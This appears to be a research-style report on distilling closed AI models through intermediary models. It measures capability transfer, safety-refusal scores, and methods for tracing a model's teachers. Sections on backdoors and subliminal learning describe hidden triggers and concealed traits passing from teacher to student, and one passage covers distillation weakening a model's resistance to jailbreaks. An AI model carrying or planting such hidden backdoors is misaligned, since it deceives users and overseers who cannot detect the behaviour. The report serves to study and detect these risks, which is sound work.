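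The choice of b matters just as much in larger experiments. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a public collection of 939,000 instructions with answers. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned directly from the same collection, and others also learned from the teacher. Over five tests of reasoning, science and instruction-following, the teacher averaged 66.41. The student without a teacher averaged 51.57, the student that learned from the teacher's probabilities 51.52, and a third student, trained on answers the teacher had written, 50.53.

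The distilled students would show a respectable r if it were measured from the untrained model. But r is about zero when measured from the student trained on the same data without a teacher, even though the teacher was still nearly 15 points ahead. Distillation helped by up to 5 points with 10,000 examples, with the advantage fading above about 80,000. When Liu and colleagues used a stronger teacher that had trained on much more than the shared collection, distillation raised the student's average by about 4 points even with the full dataset. In a chain, a closed model's contribution therefore depends on what else the intermediary's maker had available. Ten thousand answers from Claude would matter more to a laboratory with little data of its own than to one that already had a million good examples.

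Evidence about harder, more practical work comes mainly from the closed models' owners. In the Wallstreetcn article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 (2026) reports that Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, where models must fix real faults in software projects. Students trained on the full traces scored 80.4 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for those trained only on summaries.

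The paper gives neither the student's starting score nor the teacher's, so r can't be calculated for either case. If Claude began 20 points ahead of the student, the 8.6 points lost by using summaries equal 43 percent of that gap; if it began 40 points ahead, they equal about 22 percent. Either way, withholding the traces reduced the transfer without ending it. A score of 71.8 is not far below those of several finished open-weight models. Thinking Machines lists Kimi K2.5 at 76.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 80.6 on the same test, though the test conditions may have differed.

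OpenAI has reported a result in the same direction. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company trained students on coding and defensive computer security, and that those given exact traces did better than those given high-level summaries. The advantage remained after a light round of reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues, by contrast, found that such differences can almost vanish, but they worked with small models and mathematics, where a program can check every answer and reinforcement learning works well. Long coding tasks may leave more for the teacher to contribute, or OpenAI's light round may have been too short to close the gap. O'Shei gives no scores, so the size of the remaining advantage is unknown. Both companies also have a commercial reason to show that hidden traces are worth protecting.

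### Chains of two or more hops

Few published experiments pass an ability through two or more language models in turn and score each model under the same conditions. Distillation researchers normally stop at one student. Multiplying recovery fractions therefore rests on an assumption that nobody has tested well on chains that run from a closed model to a downstream developer.

The main experiment of Allouah and colleagues happens to include such a chain. The teacher, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was a model DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so training the student, again Llama-3.2-3B, was the second hop. The teacher solved 87.22 percent of the GSM8K problems and the student about 57 percent after training. If the student started at 0.76 percent, as in the other experiment, r was 0.65. On MATH, the teacher scored 61.78 percent and the student 15.17 percent, so r was 0.23.

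If both hops of a chain had an r of 0.65, 42 percent of the original gap would survive, and at 0.23 only about 5 percent would. The two values come from different mathematics tests of the same teacher and student, so a single figure for how much capability passes on would mean little without the test it refers to. The calculation can't include the first hop, from R1 to its 7-billion-parameter student, because Allouah and colleagues didn't test R1 or the original Qwen model. DeepSeek's own scores can't be used instead, because they aren't comparable. DeepSeek reported 92.8 percent for this student on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, over 30 points more than Allouah and colleagues measured on their sample. Allouah and colleagues cut the student's answers off at about 1,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's training examples averaged about 5,400, which probably explains much of the difference.

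The accidental chain also suggests that more hops don't always mean less capability. The student of the second-hand teacher scored about 57 percent on GSM8K, slightly more than the students of Gemini, Claude and GPT, and its MATH score fell within their range. A small open-weight teacher thus did about as well as much stronger closed ones. One reason may be that the closed models' students had less to learn from, since Allouah and colleagues describe the closed services' traces as summaries. Another may be that a small student can more easily follow a small teacher's way of working. The formula leaves out both effects because it includes the teacher's score but not how well its traces explain its reasoning.

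DeepSeek's development of R1 also involved repeated hops. Javaheri and colleagues count three cycles in which DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on example solutions, improved it by reinforcement learning, and used the improved model to write better examples for the next cycle. Each cycle included a hop through outputs, but the reinforcement learning made up for whatever that hop had lost. An intermediary's maker can also improve its model by reinforcement learning before publishing it. The model may then be a better teacher for the second hop than it was right after the first, and some of what it teaches did not come from the closed model.

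To measure a chain properly, researchers would have to test the closed model, the intermediary and the downstream student on the same problems with the same software. They would also have to train a control for each student, with the same data and effort but without the teacher's answers. They would then have to repeat the measurement after reinforcement learning. For commercial models, only the developers could build the controls.

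### Inkling beside Kimi K2.5

Thinking Machines' Inkling shows how little finished scores reveal. The company published its results in one table with those of its admitted teacher, Kimi K2.5. This is a selection, in percentages:

| Test | What it covers | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | expert questions in many fields | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | the same, with search and other tools | 46.0 | 50.2 |
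| AIME 2026 | competition mathematics | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | faults in software projects | 77.6 | 76.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | harder software tasks | 54.3 | 50.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | work at a command line | 63.8 | 51.3 |
| MCP Atlas | use of outside tools | 74.1 | 64.0 |
| BrowseComp | obscure facts on the web | 77.1 | 74.9 |
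| SimpleQA Verified | short factual questions | 43.9 | 36.9 |
| IFBench | following exact instructions | 79.8 | 70.2 |
| MMMU Pro | questions about images | 73.5 | 75.0 |

Outside safety and audio, the full table has 18 results with scores for both models, and Inkling is ahead on 15. Someone who took s and t from the table would conclude that Inkling had recovered everything Kimi K2.5 could teach and more.

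The table doesn't give b, the score of an Inkling trained without Kimi's data. On SWE-bench Verified, r would be 1.05 if b were 60, 1.12 if b were 70 and 2 if b were 76. All three values fit the published scores, but training with Kimi's data would account for 17.6 points of Inkling's score if b were 60 and 1.6 points if b were 76. That training may also have added nothing, in which case b would be 77.6.

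Inkling was trained on Kimi's answers between its initial training and its extensive reinforcement learning, and either of those other stages could account for much of its ability. Thinking Machines also says that much of Inkling's internal design follows DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with a published design, so Inkling draws on another laboratory's work without having copied its answers. Inkling's 12.5-point lead on Terminal-Bench is hard to attribute to imitation of Kimi K2.5, which scored only 51.3. Reinforcement learning, another teacher or the way the company ran the test would explain it better.

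Differences in how the models were tested are large enough to affect the comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, Thinking Machines ran Inkling with its own simple set-up and took the other models' scores from their developers. On Terminal-Bench, it used its own software for Inkling and the developers' figures for other models where it could find them. Kimi K2.5 scored 74.9 on BrowseComp when software managed how much of its earlier reading it kept in view. Without this help it scored 60.6, which is the figure Moonshot's Kimi Team compared with Claude. This change of set-up added 14.3 points, more than any difference between the two models in the selection above.

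A usable estimate would need two copies of Inkling from the same stage of training. Thinking Machines would fine-tune one on the data it actually used and the other on the same amount of data with none from Kimi, then give both the same reinforcement learning. The company hasn't published such a comparison. The table shows that Inkling and Kimi K2.5 score similarly on many tests, but not how much of either model's capability came from the other, and it shows even less about any contribution from Claude.

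### How much distillation explains

The lack of the same comparison also contributes to a larger dispute about how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories keep up with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason they have kept up. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) is slightly more cautious, describing extensive use of distillation to help overseas laboratories keep pace. In February, Anthropic had written that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but did not specify the fraction. Both the government and the company were arguing for action against distillation when they made these claims.

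Lambert disagrees, arguing in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (written as natolambert) that distillation's effect has been shrinking. He says developers mainly use it to start a model off, by fine-tuning on perhaps a million good examples. They then generate and filter more data of their own and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning. When this second phase was small, the examples accounted for most of the improvement over the base model. The examples' share of the final performance has fallen as laboratories have expanded that phase.

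He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams that publish their full training recipes, such as the developers of the open model Olmo, have struggled to improve their results by switching to the strongest available teacher, and a smaller, unexpected model often works better. If he is right, a Chinese laboratory that lost access to Claude could get much of the same benefit from open-weight models. The results of Allouah and colleagues fit this argument, at least for school mathematics and a very small student model.

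Lambert also doubts that Chinese laboratories gain much by having a closed model grade answers during reinforcement learning. He says that such grading is expensive and unreliable, and that the numbers Anthropic had disclosed were very small. That description fits the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February better than the 12.1 million it counted over 14 days in July, though only some of the July exchanges were requests for grading.

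Epoch AI measures the benefit by how much computing power it saves. Its analysis concerns companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Such a company can try to invent better methods than its richer rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Epoch AI expects little relative advantage from the first two, because the richer companies run more experiments, can pay more for researchers, and can copy in turn, especially from laboratories that publish their models. Training on outputs favours the company that is behind, because the leader has no better model to learn from.

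The evidence for the size of this advantage is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges:

- Qwen models distilled from R1 reached their scores on science questions with several times less computing power than their pretraining would otherwise have needed. For mathematics the saving was a factor of a hundred or more, a difference so large that Epoch AI distrusts both figures as a general guide.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so its own contribution was at most sixfold.
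- Human judges preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the smaller model does clearly worse on some tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The amount of data is unlikely to be the obstacle. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distill R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Across the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, that averages about 7,700 tokens each, a plausible length for coding work.

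Lambert and Epoch AI disagree less than they first appear to. Epoch AI cites Lambert's point that a developer still has to build its own reinforcement learning, and a small share of training can save a lot of computing power if it makes the rest of the training work. Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues support that combination in small models. Neither Lambert's analysis nor Epoch AI's supports the stronger claim that distillation is the main reason for Chinese progress. Establishing that would require knowing how good the Chinese models would have been without American outputs, and no outsider has seen a version trained without them.

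It is also uncertain how much the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by a fairly steady margin, and quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that the gap might be widening. Newer models may have changed this, but researchers need to measure any narrowing before they can explain it.

Distillation probably matters most for tasks that a closed model can do and no open model can do yet. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. An initial set of worked answers from a leading model could get a student model started on such problems, and no open-weight teacher could supply equivalent answers. An average score across many subjects would hide this gain, because the student's other scores might hardly change.

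## What happens to safeguards and hidden traits

A student can learn to program from a closed model without learning to refuse the requests that model refuses. A developer who wants a coding model fine-tunes it on solved coding tasks, few of which the teacher would refuse. A filter for correct solutions, like the one DeepSeek used for R1's students, would probably remove any refusals. The student will refuse harmful requests only if its developer keeps refusals in the data, adds separate safety training, or starts from a model that already refuses.

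Some safeguards cannot pass through outputs because they are not part of the model. Anthropic uses a separate classifier to block certain biological content and bans accounts that break its rules. Neither safeguard comes with a downloaded open-weight student.

Most students start from a model that has had some safety training, but distillation can weaken its safeguards. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless instructions made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. Including safe answers to harmful requests doesn't always help. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on a teacher's responses to make them resist jailbreaks, prompts designed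 to get around a model's safeguards, became less safe. The paper suggests that distillation magnified small flaws in the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, which complied with 3.1 percent of the jailbreaks.

Further training can restore some of the lost safety. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 25.3 percent in safety after training on safety data from a Qwen model, though its reasoning got worse. The effects also vary with the kind of safety. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes about twice as often (10.5 percent versus 4.9 percent), but in one privacy test they leaked information about half as often (49.7 percent versus 96.5 percent).

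### Safety scores along the chain

In a February announcement, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and, more cautiously, that they are unlikely to retain them. Thinking Machines published safety scores for Inkling and eight other models, which allow a rough check of this claim. FORTRESS tests whether a model refuses harmful requests about weapons and violence (the adversarial score) and whether it answers harmless requests that resemble them (the benign score). StrongREJECT consists of plainly harmful requests. Higher percentages are better in all three columns.

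| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Inkling | 78.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 98.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6 | 97.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 65.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
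| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 98.5 | 98.6 |

Taken literally, Anthropic's first statement is wrong about the Chinese models in the table. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro refuse plainly harmful requests as reliably as Claude does. They do much worse on the harder requests in FORTRESS, so "weaker safeguards" would be a fair description, at least for these two.

Inkling scored almost 24 points higher on the adversarial test than Kimi K2.5, its admitted teacher. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to its own specification of safe behaviour, and that training could override what Inkling had learned from Kimi's answers. Scores also vary widely among the laboratories that Anthropic accuses. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 scored about twice as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro and higher than Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moonshot's score rose 11.5 points between K2.5 and K2.6.

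This pattern suggests that each developer's safety training matters more than a model's lineage. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, supports this. It found that refusal behaviour varied less within a model family than between families, even over several generations, and attributed this to the developers' safety goals in post-training.

The table does not measure what was lost in distillation from Claude to Kimi. Claude Fable 5 cannot have taught K2.5 because it came out months later, so the 42-point difference between them is not a loss from distillation. There is also no score for a version of Inkling trained without Kimi's data. Fable scored high on the adversarial requests, but it apparently also refused nearly half of the harmless ones, and a closed model's score may include the effect of filters that run outside the model. Thinking Machines has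 an interest in making its own product look good, although its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play.

The scores also apply only to the models as their developers released them. Anyone can retrain published weights to remove refusals, which is why Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says refusals are not a "durable safeguard" for an open model. To test its models without refusals, the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and found that they offered no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did. This suggests that Inkling's release added little risk, but that conclusion depends on what other models anyone can already download.

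### Dangerous abilities from harmless examples

Missing refusals matter more if the student has also gained dangerous abilities. In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous tasks in biology and computer security even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Its explanation is that distillation transfers general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. The report gives no scores for this finding, so outsiders can't judge the size of the gain, and Anthropic uses the finding to argue for stopping distillation.

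The mechanism is plausible because the student may already have learned the facts in earlier training. Thinking Machines proposes that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, which a developer could leave out of a model's initial training. It concedes that a model with strong general reasoning might work out the missing material itself. If facts and reasoning do combine in this way, distillation would be most dangerous in a student that already has the facts, and removing dangerous subjects from the distillation data would not be enough to prevent that danger.

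### Benchmark knowledge and backdoors

A student can acquire properties of its teacher that no one would notice by reading the training text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* by fine-tuning some teachers on benchmark questions and giving others a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Each teacher then wrote either sequences of numbers or answers to 3,000 ordinary questions. Students from the same model family as their teacher learned either from this text or from the teacher's probabilities.

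Benchmark knowledge passed through plain text. The students' average score on GPQA Diamond rose from 26.3 percent to 31.1 percent after they trained on a benchmark-trained teacher's ordinary answers, and to 29.4 percent after they trained on numbers it generated. A control makes the gain from numbers less impressive. The smallest student scored 28.3 percent with numbers from an ordinary teacher, which had not trained on the benchmark, and 29.8 percent with numbers from the benchmark-trained teacher, a difference of three questions out of 198. The evidence is stronger on ARC-Challenge, a larger test of school science, where the same student scored 47.4 percent with the ordinary teacher's numbers and 56.3 percent with the benchmark-trained teacher's.

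If a teacher trained on a benchmark's questions, its student's score on that benchmark can rise without a matching rise in general ability, and searching the student's training data for those questions would find nothing. This complicates any estimate of how much capability a distillation hop passed on.

The backdoor behaved differently. The teachers refused almost every request containing the trigger, but students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7 percent on average, no more than before distillation. Students that learned from probabilities refused 20.5 percent on average, and 85.5 percent in the most extreme case. Ordinary prompts seldom contain the trigger, so the teacher's sampled answers hardly ever show the hidden behaviour, but its full probabilities can contain traces of it. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once and used two model families, so the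 exact percentages are uncertain.

Hidden traits can still pass through plain text. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They trained other copies of the same Qwen model on the teacher's number sequences. With access to the teacher's probabilities and about 90,000 sequences, the students answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and never on the others. A student that saw only the numbers needed 4.5 million sequences, and it reached 17.0 percent before falling to 8.5 percent by the end of training.

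### Subliminal learning

These experiments grew out of *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues. Cloud's team gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write number sequences that didn't mention owls. A student model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the trait passed as long as teacher and student shared a base model, meaning both started from the same weights.

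A simplified calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose the base model has weights θ and fine-tuning changes them by a small amount d, so that the teacher's weights are θ + d. For a given input, let J describe how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the base's by about J d. If a student starts at θ and takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

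step = η Jᵀ J d

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

d · step = η |J d|² ≥ 0

If the student and teacher share a base model, the overlap between their weight changes is never negative, whatever the input is about. A student that imitates the teacher on numbers moves toward the teacher's weights, and the teacher's preference for owls comes from that same change in the weights. The calculation doesn't guarantee this for a student with a different base, because that student responds to training differently.

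In a related explanation, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns the teacher's steering vector, a fixed pattern that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. It also argues that transfer to other models is weaker because part of the vector is specific to the model it came from.

In an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a skill passed between copies of the same model but not to a different model. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained another copy of the same Qwen model on only the text of 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. Nvidia's Nemotron, trained on the Qwen teacher's answers, scored 9.5 percent, about the same as its control's 9.3 percent.

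Hidden traits can also pass between models that don't share a base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted how often a student's preference for that animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, this happened in 97 percent of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, it happened in 14 percent of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points in those runs. Some of the strongest transfer between different models required so much training that the student's language ability declined.

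Experiments with numbers may also underestimate the risk for ordinary distillation, which uses prose and code. Tang and colleagues cite two other groups that passed preferences between model families through natural-language text, even after filtering out references to those preferences. Such text can carry related meanings that a filter misses.

A trait can also survive many hops. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a preference for owls and ran chains of ten students, each trained on number sequences from the model before it. The teachers always mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal. The first students did so 55.6 percent of the time and the tenth 21.1 percent, so each hop after the first preserved about 90 percent of the rate on average. But every student was a fresh copy of the same base model, and the researchers picked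 two of the three chains because their teachers had produced plenty of usable numbers. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, few sequences passed the filter, and the trait died out.

The tenth students stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the standard instructions that precede each prompt, but their internal activity still leaned toward the teachers' preference. A developer who tests a downstream model under one set of instructions could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

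### Hidden traits in a two-hop chain

Claude and Kimi do not share a base model, and outsiders normally get only text from Claude. A strong hidden trait is therefore unlikely to have passed from Claude to Kimi K2.5 through text unrelated to that trait, even if Moonshot did train on Claude's answers. Habits visible in the answers, such as a tone or a recurring mistake, could still have passed through ordinary imitation.

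K2.5 and Inkling also have different base models, and Inkling's other teachers might weaken any hidden signal further. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), a small network learned to recognise digits from a teacher's seemingly irrelevant outputs, and adding a second teacher with different starting weights cut its accuracy from 64.3 to 34.8 percent. However, an experiment on digits is weak evidence about language models.

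The risk is higher when a developer distills from one version of an open-weight model into another copy of the same base. The developer can also train on the teacher's full probabilities, which transferred backdoors far better than training on text did. Tang and colleagues found that training on probabilities also passed preferences between different models, in 26 of the 30 pairs they tested. The second hop can therefore pass on hidden traits more readily than the first, for the same reason it can be better at passing on skill.

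If a developer fine-tunes the intermediary's weights, the copy inherits hidden traits and backdoors directly, without any of these channels. In either form of the second hop, a hidden trait is more likely to come from the intermediary's maker than from the closed model at the start of the chain.

The intermediary's maker can also add traits deliberately. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write replies that would satisfy censors to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to answer directly on topics that may be censored, and reports that Inkling strongly resisted censorship in a test by the AI company Cognition. Because of that training, the result does not show whether Kimi's answers had initially made Inkling more evasive.

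## Testing a model for its teachers and ancestors

When a developer does not disclose a model's origins or has incomplete records, an auditor can look for traces in the model itself. A fine-tuned copy's parameters usually stay close to the original's, but a student trained on another model's outputs may resemble its teacher only in how it writes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, so a test for shared weights would detect its relationship to Qwen but not to R1.

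In second-hand distillation, the intermediary learns from the closed model's outputs, not its weights, so tests for shared weights can connect a downstream model to the intermediary but not to the closed model.

### Tests for shared weights

The quickest check is to download both models' tokenizer files, which developers publish with the weights, and compare the token lists. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps the original's tokenizer because its parameters are tied to that numbered list of tokens. A clear mismatch is therefore evidence against a simple copy, but a match is only weak evidence of one, because a developer can adopt another laboratory's tokenizer and still train a model from scratch.

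Model provenance testing, which Nikolic and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs only the models' answers. The auditor gives the suspect model and a proposed ancestor the same prompts and measures how often they continue in the same way, then compares this with how often the suspect agrees with unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the proposed ancestor more often than chance can explain, the test reports a relationship.

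Of the weight tests, this one has the best error rates. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran it on 160 pairs of a base model and its descendant, and on 2,400 pairs of unrelated models. It found 91.25 percent of the true pairs, and 99.32 percent of its matches were correct. That works out to 146 true pairs found and one false match, a false-positive rate of about 0.04 percent.

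Palimpsestic membership inference uses the order of a model's training data. Models tend to memorize recent examples slightly better than early ones. If a suspect model gives higher probabilities to examples from late in another model's training run than to earlier ones, it probably descends from that run. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model's probabilities should not follow the order. The auditor needs the ancestor's training order, which usually only its developer has, and either the suspect's probabilities or a large amount of text the suspect generated.

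A match between two models does not show which came first, so Li and colleagues compare them with a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. The auditor needs the weights of all three and must already know that they are related. Suppose a parent has weights p, and two developers fine-tune it into children with weights p + u and p + v. If each model's weights are treated as a point, the three points form a triangle. Independent fine-tuning runs usually push the weights in unrelated directions, so the lines from the parent to the two children are almost at right angles, and the cosine of the angle between them is near 0. If u and v have the same length, the angle at each child's corner is about 45 degrees, with a cosine of about 0.71. The auditor computes the cosine at the corner of each of the two models being compared and judges the one with the lower cosine to be the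 parent.

Li and colleagues also work out when the rule fails. Let ρ be the cosine between u and v, and let λ be the length of u divided by the length of v, where v belongs to the witness. The rule correctly picks the parent of the first child only if

ρ < λ / 2

If the witness changed ten times as much as the child, ρ must be below 0.05. The rule is therefore least reliable when comparing a lightly fine-tuned copy with a heavily trained witness.

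The rule picked the right parent in 95.3 percent of cases across 176 language models from 16 families, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the original base model in all 16 families. Li and colleagues also ordered the models correctly in all five chains of successive fine-tuning they tried. They treated developers' declarations on Hugging Face as the true family relationships, so the scores depend on those declarations being right.

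### Tests for a teacher's outputs

A student that learned from text picks up its teacher's habits of phrasing as well as its answers. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, look for these habits in grammar. In mathematics, for example, Qwen-3-8B often writes "let me", Llama-3.3-70B numbers its steps under headings, and GPT-OSS-120B drops small words, as in "Thus answer:". Their method, SCOUT, needs only text from the suspect and from each candidate teacher:

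1. The auditor asks the suspect and all the candidates the same questions, usually 200 of them, and keeps the first 2,000 characters of each answer.
2. Software replaces every word with its part of speech and counts each run of three, four or five tags.
3. It averages each candidate's counts into a profile and discards the 15 percent of patterns that vary least between candidates.
4. It measures the distance from each of the suspect's answers to each profile, as 1 minus the cosine between their counts.
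5. It adjusts these distances for how close the other candidates are to the same profile, and names the candidate with the lowest adjusted score.

The score for a suspect S and a candidate T is

Z(S, T) = average of [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T)

where δᵢ is the suspect's distance from T's profile on question i, μᵢ is the other candidates' average distance from it on that question, and σ is the spread of their distances. Suppose the suspect is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.34 from candidate B. A looks closer, but if the other candidates average 0.31 from A and 0.50 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases, the scores are −0.2 for A and −3.2 for B. A writes in a common style that everyone resembles, while the suspect is unusually close to B. If the best two scores are too close together, SCOUT names nobody.

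To measure error rates, Jang and colleagues trained small open-weight models on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers. They kept the students that had improved, 19 for mathematics and 19 for conversation. They tested each student with its real teacher among four candidates, then removed the teacher to see whether the method would wrongly accept one of the other three. A detection counted only if the method gave the right answer on two separate sets of questions.

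| Method | Mathematics: teacher found | Mathematics: false match | Conversation: teacher found | Conversation: false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| DistillDetect | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| PoS Templates | 14 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Mistral model as judge | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Solar model as judge | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

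DistillDetect compares the student's probabilities with those of the same model before distillation, so it needs that earlier version. PoS Templates trains a classifier on the parts of speech in individual answers. Language-model judges read the answers and pick a teacher.

SCOUT's lack of false matches is encouraging, but 19 trials is a small sample. A method with a false-positive rate of 15 percent would produce no false matches in 19 trials about 5 percent of the time. The cut-off for accepting a match is also hard to set for an unfamiliar teacher. When Jang and colleagues set it without any data from the teacher being tested, correct decisions in mathematics fell from 74 of 76 to 58 of 76, although there were still no false matches.

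Other tests need more access or answer a narrower question. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the auditor has the student's weights but can only query the teacher. The auditor constructs inputs, runs them through the student and each candidate teacher, and picks the candidate whose outputs are most similar to the student's. Shi and colleagues apply this to image classifiers, using a generator they train to make the inputs, and to image generators, which they prompt with an empty string. An image classifier returns a short list of probabilities that is easy to compare, but a closed language model usually returns only text.

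*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) traces the origins of individual sentences in a distilled model's reasoning. The method feeds each sentence back into the distilled model, its teacher and the student before distillation, and takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities from each model. If the mean is 0.6 for the teacher and 0.1 for the original student, the sentence is attributed to the teacher. If it is about 0.3 for both but 0.7 for the distilled model, distillation only strengthened something the student could already write. Sentences attributed to the teacher and sentences strengthened by distillation together made up over 70 percent of the total, on average, in the distilled models studied.

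This analysis is better suited to explaining a known hop than to finding an unknown one. It needs probabilities from all three models, and outsiders rarely get these from a closed teacher. The closed model's owner could run it on a suspected open-weight student, but only with the right earlier version of that student.

### Marks planted in advance

A provider can also watermark its outputs to make them easier to trace. A common method uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each position, then slightly raises the probability of the green ones. The text looks ordinary to readers, but green tokens appear more often than chance would predict. A student trained on this text picks up a weaker form of the same bias.

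To test a suspect, the provider takes n pieces of text, works out the green list after each one, and finds the average probability g that the suspect continues with a green token. It can read these probabilities from an open-weight model or estimate them by sampling from a closed one. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, show that an unrelated model would reach g or higher with a probability of at most

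p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

When γ is 0.50 and g is 0.52, 1,000 pieces of text give a p of 0.45, which is no evidence, while 10,000 pieces give a p of 0.0003.

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but makes the provider's answers worse. The older method raises every green token equally, including words so unlikely that the student will hardly ever learn to use them. Xu and colleagues instead use a freely available model as a stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in gives token t a probability q(t), and L is the total probability it gives to green tokens, they adjust the teacher's score for t in proportion to

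q(t) × (1 − L) if t is green, and −q(t) × L if t is red

Suppose the green word "about" has a probability of 0.6, the red word "roughly" has a probability of 0.3, and L is 0.65. "About" gains 0.21 and "roughly" loses 0.195, while a green word with a probability of 0.001 gains almost nothing. The method makes its largest changes where they are most likely to affect what the student learns. On GSM8K, at the same level of teacher accuracy, it gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the older watermark. An auditor who required a p-value below 0.05 would have caught the student only with the new method.

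*How To Catch a Distilled Model* describes another planted signature and reports that its algorithm can work whether the student learned from probabilities or from text alone. A watermark's main advantage over comparing styles is that the auditor does not have to guess who the other possible teachers are. The secret key is random, so the provider can calculate the false-positive rate directly, which would also matter for proof in court. But only the holder of the key can run the test, and a provider cannot add a mark to answers that a distiller has already collected.

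### Kimi K3 calling itself Claude

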